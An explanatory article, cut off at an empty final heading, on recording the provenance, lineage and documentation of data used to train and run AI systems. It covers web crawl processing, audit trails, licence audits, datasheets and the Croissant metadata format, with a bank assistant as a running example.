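# Transparency, traceability and documentation of data in AI systems

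## What a data record is and why an AI system needs one

A data record describes what data an AI system took in at one step of its development or use, what happened to that data, and who made those decisions. Most AI systems now in use learn from data and continue to handle data once they are running. A developer gathers text, images or measurements, filters them, and uses them to train a model. An organisation then connects the model to its own documents and software and lets people ask it questions. Engineers need records of these steps to repeat or repair their own work, and outsiders need them because most of these steps destroy the evidence of what came before.

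A large language model is a good example to follow. It is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

### From a web page to a trained model

Suppose a credit union publishes a page in 2019 that explains fixed and adjustable mortgage rates. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose periodic copies of the web are used in most large training collections, later copies the page and stores it with its address and the time of the fetch. The copy does not include the correction that the credit union posted a month later. If nobody recorded the site's terms of use on the day of the fetch, nobody can show afterwards what the publisher allowed.

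*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI prepared web data for an open model family, starting with 104 Common Crawl releases that held 252.6 billion documents. Software first reduced each page to plain text, which can remove a date, a byline or a licence notice. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared four widely used web pipelines with its own and found that none of the four kept page metadata such as the publication date. The Olmo team then applied rules against spam addresses, very short or very long pages, excess symbols, repetition and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. The remaining files don't show which rule removed a missing page.

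Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents. The team then looked for near-copies, pages that differed only in a header or footer, and kept the most recently crawled page from each cluster. If a comparison website had copied the credit union's page, the team could well have kept the copy, and the stored address would then point to the wrong publisher. The team also removed passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the collection, which are likely to include long legal disclaimers. This left 9.7 billion documents.

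Classifiers sorted these by topic and quality, and the team chose how often to repeat each group. One example curve drops the bottom 40 per cent and includes the top 5 per cent seven times. So whether the mortgage page appeared in the training data seven times or not at all depended on a classifier's score and a mixing ratio, neither of which is recorded in the page itself. The final mix, with academic papers, code and other sources added, came to 5.93 trillion tokens. The project is unusually open, but even so, the team describes the training mixes it released as reconstructions of the data it sampled during the actual runs.

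Training then puts the data in order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a loader that joins documents into one long stream, with a separator after each, and slices the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. The mortgage page may share a window with half a recipe. A seed, the starting number for the random generators, fixes the order. In conventional loaders, the order also depends on the number of machines used, so the seed alone is not enough to recover it. Even with the same data and training procedure, a person would normally get a slightly different model, because computers round as they add and different hardware adds numbers in different orders.

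### Why the weights cannot serve as the record

Training an AI model adjusts numbers called weights, which are saved in a file. The weights hold whatever the model learned, but nobody knows how, in general, to recover each training example's contribution from them. At each step, the training program calculates how far each example in a batch would move each weight, then combines the results, typically by averaging. If one example would move a weight by +0.3 and another by −0.1, the weight moves by +0.1. Moves of +0.2 and 0 would have had the same effect. Over billions of weights and many thousands of steps, each starting where the previous one ended, the separate contributions merge into shared totals.

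Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, contrast a model with an ordinary computer file, where one can point to the 1s and 0s that hold a given text. Even the people who built a model, they write, typically do not know what it retained or where. The exception is what researchers call memorisation, when a text leaves so strong an imprint that the model gives one continuation far more probability than any other. Lemley and Cooper report extracting what is effectively a verbatim copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. This is good evidence that the book was in the training data, but it does not show where the developer got the copy or who approved its use, and such evidence is available only for memorised texts.

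Without a record of a model's training data, an outsider can try membership inference, which means judging from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, so the results could be checked. The study matched texts from inside and outside the training set on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, so that a method could not score well just by recognising older pages. The best methods reached an AUC of 0.68, which means they had a 68% chance of ranking a random training text above a random outside text. Guessing would give 50%. These methods are therefore too unreliable to show whether a model was trained on one particular page.

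These tests mostly used a model's output probabilities, so they do not settle what an expert might extract from its weights. Work that starts from the weights has so far recovered coarser information than a list of training documents. *WARP* (2026) estimates the share of training data from each subject domain, with mean absolute errors of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-Small, both tiny by current standards. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) presents a way to select web text that can train a similar model, though the developer may not have used that text.

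*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the extent to which people can directly understand a model's internals. Interpretability research may explain how a model arrives at an answer, but it will not identify the committee that approved the training data, because the model's weights don't contain that information. Only a process record kept during the work can show what data went in, what changed and who made the decisions.

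### From a question to an answer

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an invented but realistic case. A retail bank wants an assistant, BankGPT, to explain mortgage products to customers, estimate what they can afford and refer them to the right staff. Human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. The bank's machine-learning team takes a proprietary model from an outside provider and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. A model risk committee has approved the model and the dataset. Engineers write prompt templates (standing text that goes around each question), choose settings for the length and variety of answers, and add guardrails to block clearly inappropriate content. They connect the model to the product catalogue so it can look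 up current rates and eligibility rules. Then they release the assistant behind a feature flag, a switch that makes it available to only some web and mobile users.

A customer's question does not change the model's weights, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, so nothing of the exchange remains unless another component stores it. To produce an answer, software retrieves relevant material, places it in the template with the question, and passes the whole to the model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude that a record of one such answer must capture the prompt, the retrieved material, the template and the model configuration, because the answer depends on all four. Where the software searches by similarity of meaning, they add the version of the embedding model, the program that turns text into numbers for comparison.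 Any of these can change without notice. For example, if the catalogue overwrites its rates every morning, by Wednesday it no longer holds the rates used for Tuesday's answer.

Asking the same question again is a poor substitute for a record. Models commonly draw each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce several answers. Always taking the most likely token removes that randomness in principle, though Lemley and Cooper note that numerical precision and other runtime details can still change which token is most likely. Commercial products also process the prompt before it reaches the model and filter the output before it reaches the user, and the model alone keeps no trace of either step.

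### The vocabulary of records

Provenance is the record of where data came from: its source, maker, rights and custody. For the bank's transcripts, it would include the call centre that produced them, the privacy notice that callers heard, and everyone who has held the files since. Lineage is the record of what people and programs did to the data after the bank acquired it, such as removing names or dropping short calls. Writers disagree about the boundary. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, counts the activities that produced a piece of data as part of its provenance. Darapaneni and colleagues also treat lineage as part of provenance, while Hohensinner and colleagues keep the two separate. Separate terms are useful because one record can be sound when the other is not. For example, a log of processing steps can be flawless even if the source files were stolen.

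Traceability is the ability to link a result back to the data, settings and decisions that produced it. Hohensinner and colleagues want to trace an answer through the model's weights to the original training text, which is far harder than knowing which version of a model was live. Training data attribution addresses this problem by estimating which training examples most affected a given output.

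An event log is a time-ordered list of entries that a system writes automatically as things happen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* in much the same way in its glossary of security terms, as a chronological record of system activities. Under one definition in NIST's *audit trail* entry, a reader can also use the record to reconstruct the sequence of activities around an event from start to finish. For AI, Ojewale and colleagues describe an audit trail that also links technical events to the approvals, waivers and limits of scope behind them, in a form that exposes tampering. In the bank's case, an event log might contain the line "new model version live at 14:02", and the audit trail would add who authorised the change and on what conditions.

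A system is auditable if someone other than its operator can check what happened from the records. A large log does not guarantee this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions for auditing agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems. Before the check begins, someone must fix the policy at issue, the scope, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The checker must also be able to obtain the records, so a bank that logs everything but shows its logs to nobody does not meet the conditions.

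People often use cryptographic hashes when they need to trust a record. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes at all. Under SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. A trillion-token dataset also gives 64 characters, so two parties can check that they hold identical files by comparing a single line. The Olmo 3 team found exact duplicates by comparing hashes of document text. It needed another method for near-copies, because changing even a footer produces an unrelated hash.

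A digital signature is a code that shows who vouched for a piece of data and that the data has not changed since. In a toy version of RSA, a standard signature scheme, a data supplier publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Suppose the hash of its file, shrunk for the example, is 4. The supplier raises 4 to the 7th power, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public numbers by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone edits the file so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4 and no longer matches. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, which makes it impractical to work out the secret number from the public ones. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains that the recipient can also use a signature as evidence before a third party,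 since the signer cannot easily disown it. A valid signature does not show that the data is accurate, because a supplier can sign a false statement.

### Who reads the records

Developers want to know the code version, dataset version, settings and error rates so that they can repeat a run or find a fault. Their existing tools collect much of this. Ojewale and colleagues observe that such tools often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why, because a developer looking for a bug seldom needs to know.

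*Auditable Agents* (2026) reduces the work of outside auditors and regulators to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The last question is rarely a concern for developers reading their own team's log, but it comes first for outsiders because the operator they are examining usually wrote the log.

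Affected people need shorter records in plainer language. The bank's customer would want to know what the assistant said, which facts about their finances it used, and whom to challenge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers build audit interfaces through which end users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. These interfaces would not help affected people who never use the system. The credit union whose page ended up in a training set has no conversation to inspect. It would need a record of the training data's sources, because the weak results of membership inference suggest that it could not determine on its own whether its page was used.

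### The complaint

Months after the launch of BankGPT, a branch loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer followed the assistant's guidance towards a particular mortgage, and the bank's underwriters, who assess the risk of each loan, then said that the product was unsuitable for someone with that income and risk profile. The risk and compliance teams open a review. They want to establish whether the assistant behaved within its intended scope and whether the bank followed its own controls. In many real deployments, Ojewale and colleagues write, the relevant information lies scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The investigators would ask:

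- Which fine-tuned version of the model was answering in that channel at that moment, and which version of the transcripts had gone into it?
- What did the customer type, what did the assistant reply, and which rates and eligibility rules had it drawn from the catalogue?
- Which prompt template, generation settings and guardrails were active?
- How had the team set the feature flag, and did this customer belong to the group that was supposed to see the assistant?
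- Who approved the release, and for what use?
- Had anyone applied an emergency fix since then, and on whose authority?
- Had the outside provider changed the base model in the meantime, and would the bank have known?

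## Recording where data came from

The bank's reviewers can read every word of the call transcripts used to fine-tune BankGPT, but the text will not show what callers agreed to when the bank recorded them. Someone has to write down facts like this when the data arrives, because websites change, contracts lapse and the people who made the arrangements leave.

### What to save when collecting a page

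A crawler, the program that fetches web pages, already processes most of the useful facts when it fetches a page, so it can save them with little extra work. The entries below are invented examples for the credit union's mortgage page.

| Field | Entry for the mortgage page | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The full address, after any redirects | Which publisher supplied the text, once copies exist elsewhere |
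| Time of fetch | 9 June 2019, 08:15 UTC | Whether the copy predates the correction |
| Crawler identity | CCBot, the name Common Crawl's crawler uses | Which of the site's rules applied |
| Snapshot version | The crawl release that holds this copy | Which of several copies went into training |
| Licence or terms | A saved copy of the terms page | What the publisher allowed that day |
| Opt-out signals | A saved copy of robots.txt | Whether the site had asked this crawler to stay away |
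| Consent | None sought | Whether anyone agreed, and to what |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the page as received | Whether a later copy is identical |

The crawler's name matters because a website can set different rules for each crawler in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of the site crawlers may visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains behind three open training collections. In April 2024, sites that completely blocked OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens from the largest sites in C4, one of these collections. The figure was 13.3% for Anthropic, 4.1% for Meta and 1.0% for Google's search crawler.

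Across the three full collections, the share of tokens from sites that blocked at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl. If its makers had saved no robots.txt files, a site that blocks crawlers today would look as though it had always done so.

A saved robots.txt file records only part of the publisher's position. The file covers visits by crawlers, while the terms of service can forbid particular uses of the text afterwards. Longpre and colleagues found that the two frequently disagree. Terms that restricted crawling covered 45% of C4's tokens, far more than robots.txt did. The researchers also do not treat the absence of a restriction as consent, so a collector would do better to record "no robots.txt file found" than "publisher agreed".

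### What differs between kinds of data

The owner of a crawled website may not be the person who wrote its text. A forum's owner writes its robots.txt file, but the members who wrote the posts have no equivalent way to tell crawlers what they want. A record of the site's permission therefore does not show what the writers wanted.

For licensed data, the record should include the agreement, showing who granted the rights, over which files, for which uses and until when. A label such as "MIT", the name of a common software licence, is a poor substitute because anyone who uploads a dataset can choose one. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under an MIT label although the rights holders had granted no rights. The paper also describes Bartz v. Anthropic, in which a US federal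 court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won approval in July 2026. The settlement concerned how the company had obtained the books, which is what an acquisition record documents.

User data needs a consent record linked to particular people. For the bank's callers, the record needs the wording of the notice they heard, the date, the purposes it covered, and a key linking each caller to their transcripts. Without the key, the bank cannot act when a caller withdraws consent. It also has to act before training, because Hohensinner and colleagues found no general method for erasing a person's data from a trained model.

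Human labels are judgements, such as a rating of whether an answer is harmful, so the record has to describe the people who made them. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists how data was labelled, and by whom, among the details needed to understand a model's behaviour. Longpre and colleagues report that their own annotators received individual instructions, frequent quality checks and $25–30 an hour. Keeping each person's label is also useful, because a file that stores only the majority view doesn't show disagreement, such as when two annotators mark an answer as harmful and a third marks it as fine.

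Synthetic data is text that a model wrote. Its record should name the model and version, the prompts, any human-written examples behind them, and the provider's terms when the text was generated. Providers can enforce those terms. In December 2023, OpenAI suspended the account of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, after allegations that ByteDance had trained a competing model on GPT-generated data, according to MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence*. If the generating model's training data is secret, even a complete record can't trace the text's sources beyond that model. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as a second layer of unknown sources.

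### How copying strips the record

Developers seldom train on a dataset in its original form. They merge it with others, reformat it and publish the result on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models. Other developers then start from the merged version. Each time developers republish data, they may omit a source from the documentation or replace a licence.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), a group of machine-learning and legal experts, examined the licences of 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning text, containing 1,858 datasets. They gathered every licence reported for each dataset on GitHub (a site for sharing code), Hugging Face, Papers with Code (an index of research) and elsewhere. Annotators then looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had given to the data itself, rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted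 the licences by permitted use and, where a dataset had several, counted the strictest.

| Site | No licence specified | Same category as the auditors found | More permissive than the auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The auditors searched for licences themselves and found none for 570 datasets, or 30.7%. Much of the missing information therefore still existed elsewhere, but the sharing sites had not copied it. A common mistake was to treat the licence on a project's code as if it also covered the data.

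In the last column of the table, the 27% for Hugging Face corresponds to 505 datasets, but only 122 of these carried a label allowing commercial use when the auditors had found a restriction against it. That is the error most likely to mislead a careful reader. Another 217 had no licence on the site although the auditors found one that ruled out commercial use, and 164 had a commercial label where the auditors found no data licence. The count also depends on a disputed decision by Mahari and colleagues to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competitors, as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that these terms are a contract and may not bind someone who only downloads the data.

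In a later audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared licence. Where all three had one, share-alike terms, which require adaptations to carry the same licence, reached the application in only 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Part of the higher figure is coincidence, because developers tend to choose a permissive licence whatever they have built on. The study compares licence labels, so a changed label doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

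Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked the files of datasets and models against their licence labels. Permissive licences usually require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and copyright notice, yet 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets lacked the full licence text. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 27.59% kept the copyright notice.

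Models in that audit referred to 12,514 distinct datasets, but the researchers could match only 10,193 of the names to an actual dataset. Matching often failed because the name omitted the organisation that published the dataset. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) ran into the same problem. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare any training data in their metadata, so these are also the better-documented cases. However, *Don't Trust the Label* found that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its data lacked. Settling the rights to a few popular older datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet-1K, would resolve a large share of these cases.

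### Reconstructing a dataset's ancestry

When nobody kept a record, researchers can try to work out a dataset's ancestors from what its makers wrote about it. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, automates this for post-training data, the material that developers use to adapt a model after its main training. The tool works through a queue of datasets in four steps:

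1. It checks that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and dates from 2020 or later.
2. AI agents read the dataset's description and follow its links to code, blogs and papers.
3. Other agents pick out the datasets that went into it and ignore those mentioned only for comparison or testing. For each link they store the source, the type of relationship, a confidence level and the supporting passage.
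4. A further agent merges duplicates, turns informal names into full ones, and discards weak or contradictory links.

The tool then repeats the process for every source it has found, and experts review links that fall below a confidence threshold. Starting from 70 popular datasets, it produced a family tree of 411 datasets joined by 941 links. The paper also reports 435 upstream datasets for one collection, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. That is more than the whole tree contains, so the tool probably counted some datasets several times.

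The tree revealed test questions in training sets. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and a model trained on those questions can score well without having the skill being tested. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) extended the tree to 430 datasets and searched for exact copies of benchmark questions. A training set called Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics. Its makers had not added the test themselves, but the questions came in through two earlier collections, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, which held 79.48% and 57.97% of the test.

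A link in the tree shows that text could have passed from one dataset to another, but not how much did. Light-R1-SFTData also descends from DeepScaleR, through an intermediate dataset, and it contained just 2.77% of Omni-MATH. Where documentation is vague, the agents guess the type of relationship or default to "direct inclusion". Li and colleagues give no error rate for the links, and at least one date in their results is wrong. They date FineWeb, a web collection released in 2024, to September 2021. A wrong date can cause further errors, because the tool deletes any link whose source appears newer than its descendant. They acknowledge that the method cannot find a source that a dataset's makers left out or concealed.

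Comparing the data itself avoids that dependence on documentation. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. The paper's system, ATLAS, aims to trace each problem to the book, website or competition it first came from.

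The researchers inspected 30 to 50 samples from each dataset by hand so they could remove added instructions and keep only the question and answer. A program then hashed every question and recorded the earliest-released dataset in which each hash appeared. A reworded question has a different hash, so the researchers used a language model to find matches with similar meaning for the remaining questions, and judged each match individually. If 1% or more still had no match, they looked for missing source datasets and repeated the process.

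ATLAS matched over 99.7% of 1,450,827 problems to 20 sources, though the share matched correctly could be lower. About 97,000 problems, or 6.7%, trace back to five sources that the researchers label "mixed", and several of these are training datasets that drew on earlier material. In such cases, ATLAS has found the earliest known appearance of a problem, but its author remains unknown.

Huang and colleagues also compared the training sets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked items with a similarity of at least 90%. Many differed from the test question only in spacing or symbols. The researchers also saw substantial leakage at around 80% similarity, so the true number may be higher.

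### Capture compared with reconstruction

None of these studies directly compared the labour the two approaches require, but the difference is clear. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so storing one for each of the 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team started with would take about 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A crawler needs to save robots.txt only once per site on each visit. By contrast, volunteers for the Data Provenance Initiative scanned about 500 academic papers by hand to find where the text in its datasets came from. Huang and colleagues report that their tracing still relies heavily on manual work, and that older papers and datasets are disappearing.

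Reconstruction is also less precise. Longpre and colleagues rebuilt the history of robots.txt from monthly copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and had to leave out sites the archive could not supply. Monthly copies are enough to show a trend across thousands of sites, but they might miss a rule that was in force on the day the credit union's page was fetched. Datasheets (structured descriptions of a dataset) and the summaries of sources that companies publish will have the same kinds of gaps if their writers have no acquisition records.

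Capture also has a weakness, because the collector decides what to record. A crawler that collected Books3 would have accurately copied its MIT licence label. The entry is useful only if it also records who applied the label and what right they had to do so, which someone has to check by hand.

A record made when data is acquired cannot include overlaps with tests that do not exist yet, so a developer has to search the stored data again whenever a new test appears. In one of the leaks that Huang and colleagues describe, a puzzle in Big-Math, released in early 2025, closely matches a question in a benchmark released that November. The benchmark's makers had reworked an older problem that was already in circulation.

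## Describing a dataset for people and for machines

Acquisition records describe individual pages and files. A developer deciding whether to train on a dataset also needs a description of the whole collection, including why it was built, what it leaves out and which uses it suits poorly. Dataset makers usually write this description for people, and many now add one that software can read.

### The seven parts of a datasheet

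Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. Its datasheet has about 50 questions in seven parts, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. The table gives one shortened question from each part, with invented answers for the call transcripts behind BankGPT.

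| Part | Sample question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? | To teach an assistant to explain our mortgages in English | To improve customer experience |
| Composition | Is it a sample of something larger? | 41,000 of 96,000 calls. We dropped calls under two minutes, so simple rate queries are rare | A representative sample |
| Collection process | Did you notify the people concerned? | They heard that we record calls to train staff. The notice did not mention software. Wording attached | Yes |
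| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did you keep the raw data? | Yes, the audio, along with the script that removed names | The data is clean |
| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | Judging what a caller can afford, because few callers state their income | None known |
| Distribution | Do third parties restrict its use? | The call centre's contract forbids sharing outside the bank | Internal dataset |
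| Maintenance | Will you keep older versions? | Yes, each under its own number, unless a caller withdraws consent | We update it regularly |

A bad answer can still be true. "Yes" is a true answer to the question of whether callers were notified, but it hides the fact that they were told only about staff training. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage one-word replies. They recommend that a dataset's makers read every question before collecting any data, so that they can still change the plan if an answer is awkward, and then answer each part during the stage it covers.

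The researchers refined the questions over about a year, partly by watching product teams at two large US technology companies try them. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, the researchers also replaced compliance questions with factual ones, which a dataset's makers can answer without making a legal judgement.

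Gebru and colleagues give an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of 13,233 news photographs for testing face recognition. Some answers are very good. The one on processing lists seven steps and names the face-detection software with its settings, and another reports that 77.5% of the subjects are male and 83.5% are White. Other answers, including those on the dates of collection and on ethical review, are just "Unknown" because Gebru and colleagues filled in the datasheet years later from published sources that did not contain those facts.

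The datasheet does not properly answer the question about sensitive data, such as data that reveals racial origin. The only response is that nothing is confidential because the photographs came from news stories. The datasheet also gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. Gebru and colleagues do not present datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, and a reader who needs proof has to examine the data.

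### Whether datasheets help engineers notice problems

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked whether such aids help engineers find and address ethical concerns. In an experiment published in 2021, Boyd gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a set task. The eleven who also had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and participants may read a document more carefully in a study than at work.

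### Data Cards and nutrition labels

Later proposals were meant to make the document easier to use. Google's Data Cards, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson introduced in 2022, are structured summaries for everyone who handles a dataset, including people without technical training. Their questions have three levels of detail, from a general overview to the reasons for particular decisions, so a product manager can stop reading earlier than an engineer.

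The dataset nutrition label, which Holland, Hosny and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds statistics and charts that software computes from the data. One module compares the data with a trusted outside source, such as a census. A computed figure is harder to fudge than a phrase like "a representative sample", but software cannot work out why somebody collected the data or what they told the people in it.

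### Croissant, a description for software

Programs cannot reliably use dataset descriptions if every author organises them differently. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard format for these descriptions, and the industry consortium MLCommons maintains it. A Croissant description is a text file of labelled entries, separate from the data, so a publisher can add one without changing the dataset. Its four layers cover general facts about the dataset, its files, how the files' contents form records, and what each field in a record means, such as whether a number is a latitude.

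MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) uses PASS, a collection of photographs without people, as its example. In words, the record contains:

- **General facts:** the name, a description, a Creative Commons licence, a web address and a citation.
- **Files:** a table of facts about the images and an archive holding the images, each with a download address, a file type and a hash.
- **Records:** one per image, consisting of the picture, an identifying code taken from its file name, and the date of the photograph.

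The example omits the creator and the publication date, although the specification requires both. Its hashes are also 32 characters long, half the length of a SHA-256 hash. Software can easily catch such mistakes.

Google Dataset Search lets users filter for datasets that have a Croissant record, and training tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch can use the record to load the data. Hugging Face and other hosting sites generate much of this record automatically, which helps explain why, according to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets had one by February 2026.

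The hashes let a user check a download, but only for files that don't change. For a dataset of share prices that grows daily, MLCommons recommends hashing the files for finished years but not the current year's. A user who trained on the current file would have to save their own copy or hash to show later what it contained.

Version 1.1 of Croissant, published in January 2026, adds links from a dataset to its sources and processing steps, along with machine-readable usage rules. A tag that forbids commercial use has an effect only if the software that downloads the data checks for the tag and enforces it, so MLCommons's description of Croissant as an "active enforcer" of data governance is too strong.

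### The responsible-AI extension

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) adds 20 fields to Croissant for the kind of information found in a datasheet. The fields cover collection, cleaning, labelling, personal information, biases, limitations, recommended uses and maintenance. For DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, the entries record that the makers recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for low-quality work. They also break down the remaining 104 raters by gender (57 women and 47 men), age group and ethnicity.

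Nineteen of the 20 fields accept free text, so a program can check whether an entry exists but not whether it is correct. For example, in Jain and colleagues' own sample record for ROOTS, a large multilingual text collection, the entry on biases describes safety ratings "for each conversation", which fits DICES but not ROOTS.

In 2025 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required a Croissant file for new datasets but left the extension optional. *Croissant Baker* (2026) could retrieve a file for 426 of the 497 accepted papers in the dataset track, or 85.7%. NeurIPS reported that few submissions used the extension and that 11.9% initially lacked a licence.

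Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that a minimum set of responsible-AI fields would become compulsory for 2026. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, leaving them out may be grounds for rejection. Authors have to write these entries themselves because the hosting sites fill in only the core fields. Some reviewers might not compare the entries with the data, since 11% of those who responded to the 2025 survey had not inspected the datasets directly.

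### How much people fill in

On Hugging Face, the usual document is a dataset card, a page of text that accompanies the files. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of the card files were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had a card with any text. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0% had text in all five sections of the recommended template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

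Datasets with some text in their cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads, perhaps because good cards attract users or because people are more willing to write cards for popular datasets. Even among the top 100 datasets, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up just 2.1% of the card text.

The site has grown greatly since then. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found a card file for 71.1% of 1,028,533 datasets in September 2026. The comparable figure is 58.2%, because both counts include empty files.

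Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the content of the pages for 100 popular datasets on four sites against questions drawn mainly from the datasheet. Their study, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first appeared at a 2023 conference.

| Information on the dataset's page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used it for | 95% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
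| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

Of the 38 datasets about people, only about 5% had information on consent. Site design made a large difference. All the pages on OpenML and the UCI repository described the licence, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues observe that information is far more common where a site has a dedicated place for it. But a dedicated field may not be enough if authors can leave it blank. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that only 10.2% of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets had a language in their metadata, while all had a creation date, which the site can record automatically.

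People affected by an AI system often cannot reach the documentation for its datasets. In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) studied 54 systems involved in reported incidents and could not identify the underlying model for 29 of them. For the other 25, public documents covered an average of two out of ten kinds of information about data, and for nine models they covered none.

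### Drafts written by language models

A language model can draft the missing descriptions quickly. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed, to fill in 30 Croissant fields from each of 602 dataset papers. Twenty-two annotators compared the entries for 102 of the papers with the text, and 83.4% of their 9,595 ratings judged the entry fully correct.

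That figure includes entries that the model rightly left blank, and 27.7% of the fields had no answer in the checked papers. The annotators also saw the model's entry before they judged it, which may have made them more willing to accept a plausible one. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a dataset was still changing, but much less on how its makers had prepared the data. When the researchers later compared 24 extraction systems, the largest errors were in the long responsible-AI fields, where the answer is scattered across a paper. Splitting the job among several model calls gave worse results than having one model read the whole paper at once.

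Better models should reduce these errors, but they cannot extract a fact that nobody wrote down. Fewer than a quarter of the 602 papers gave collection dates. Gebru and colleagues also object to automation in principle, because they want the questions to make a dataset's creators reconsider their choices. An automated draft can still be useful for an old dataset whose creators have moved on, if someone checks it. An unchecked error is worse than a blank, because readers can see that a blank needs filling.

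### Documents written after the fact

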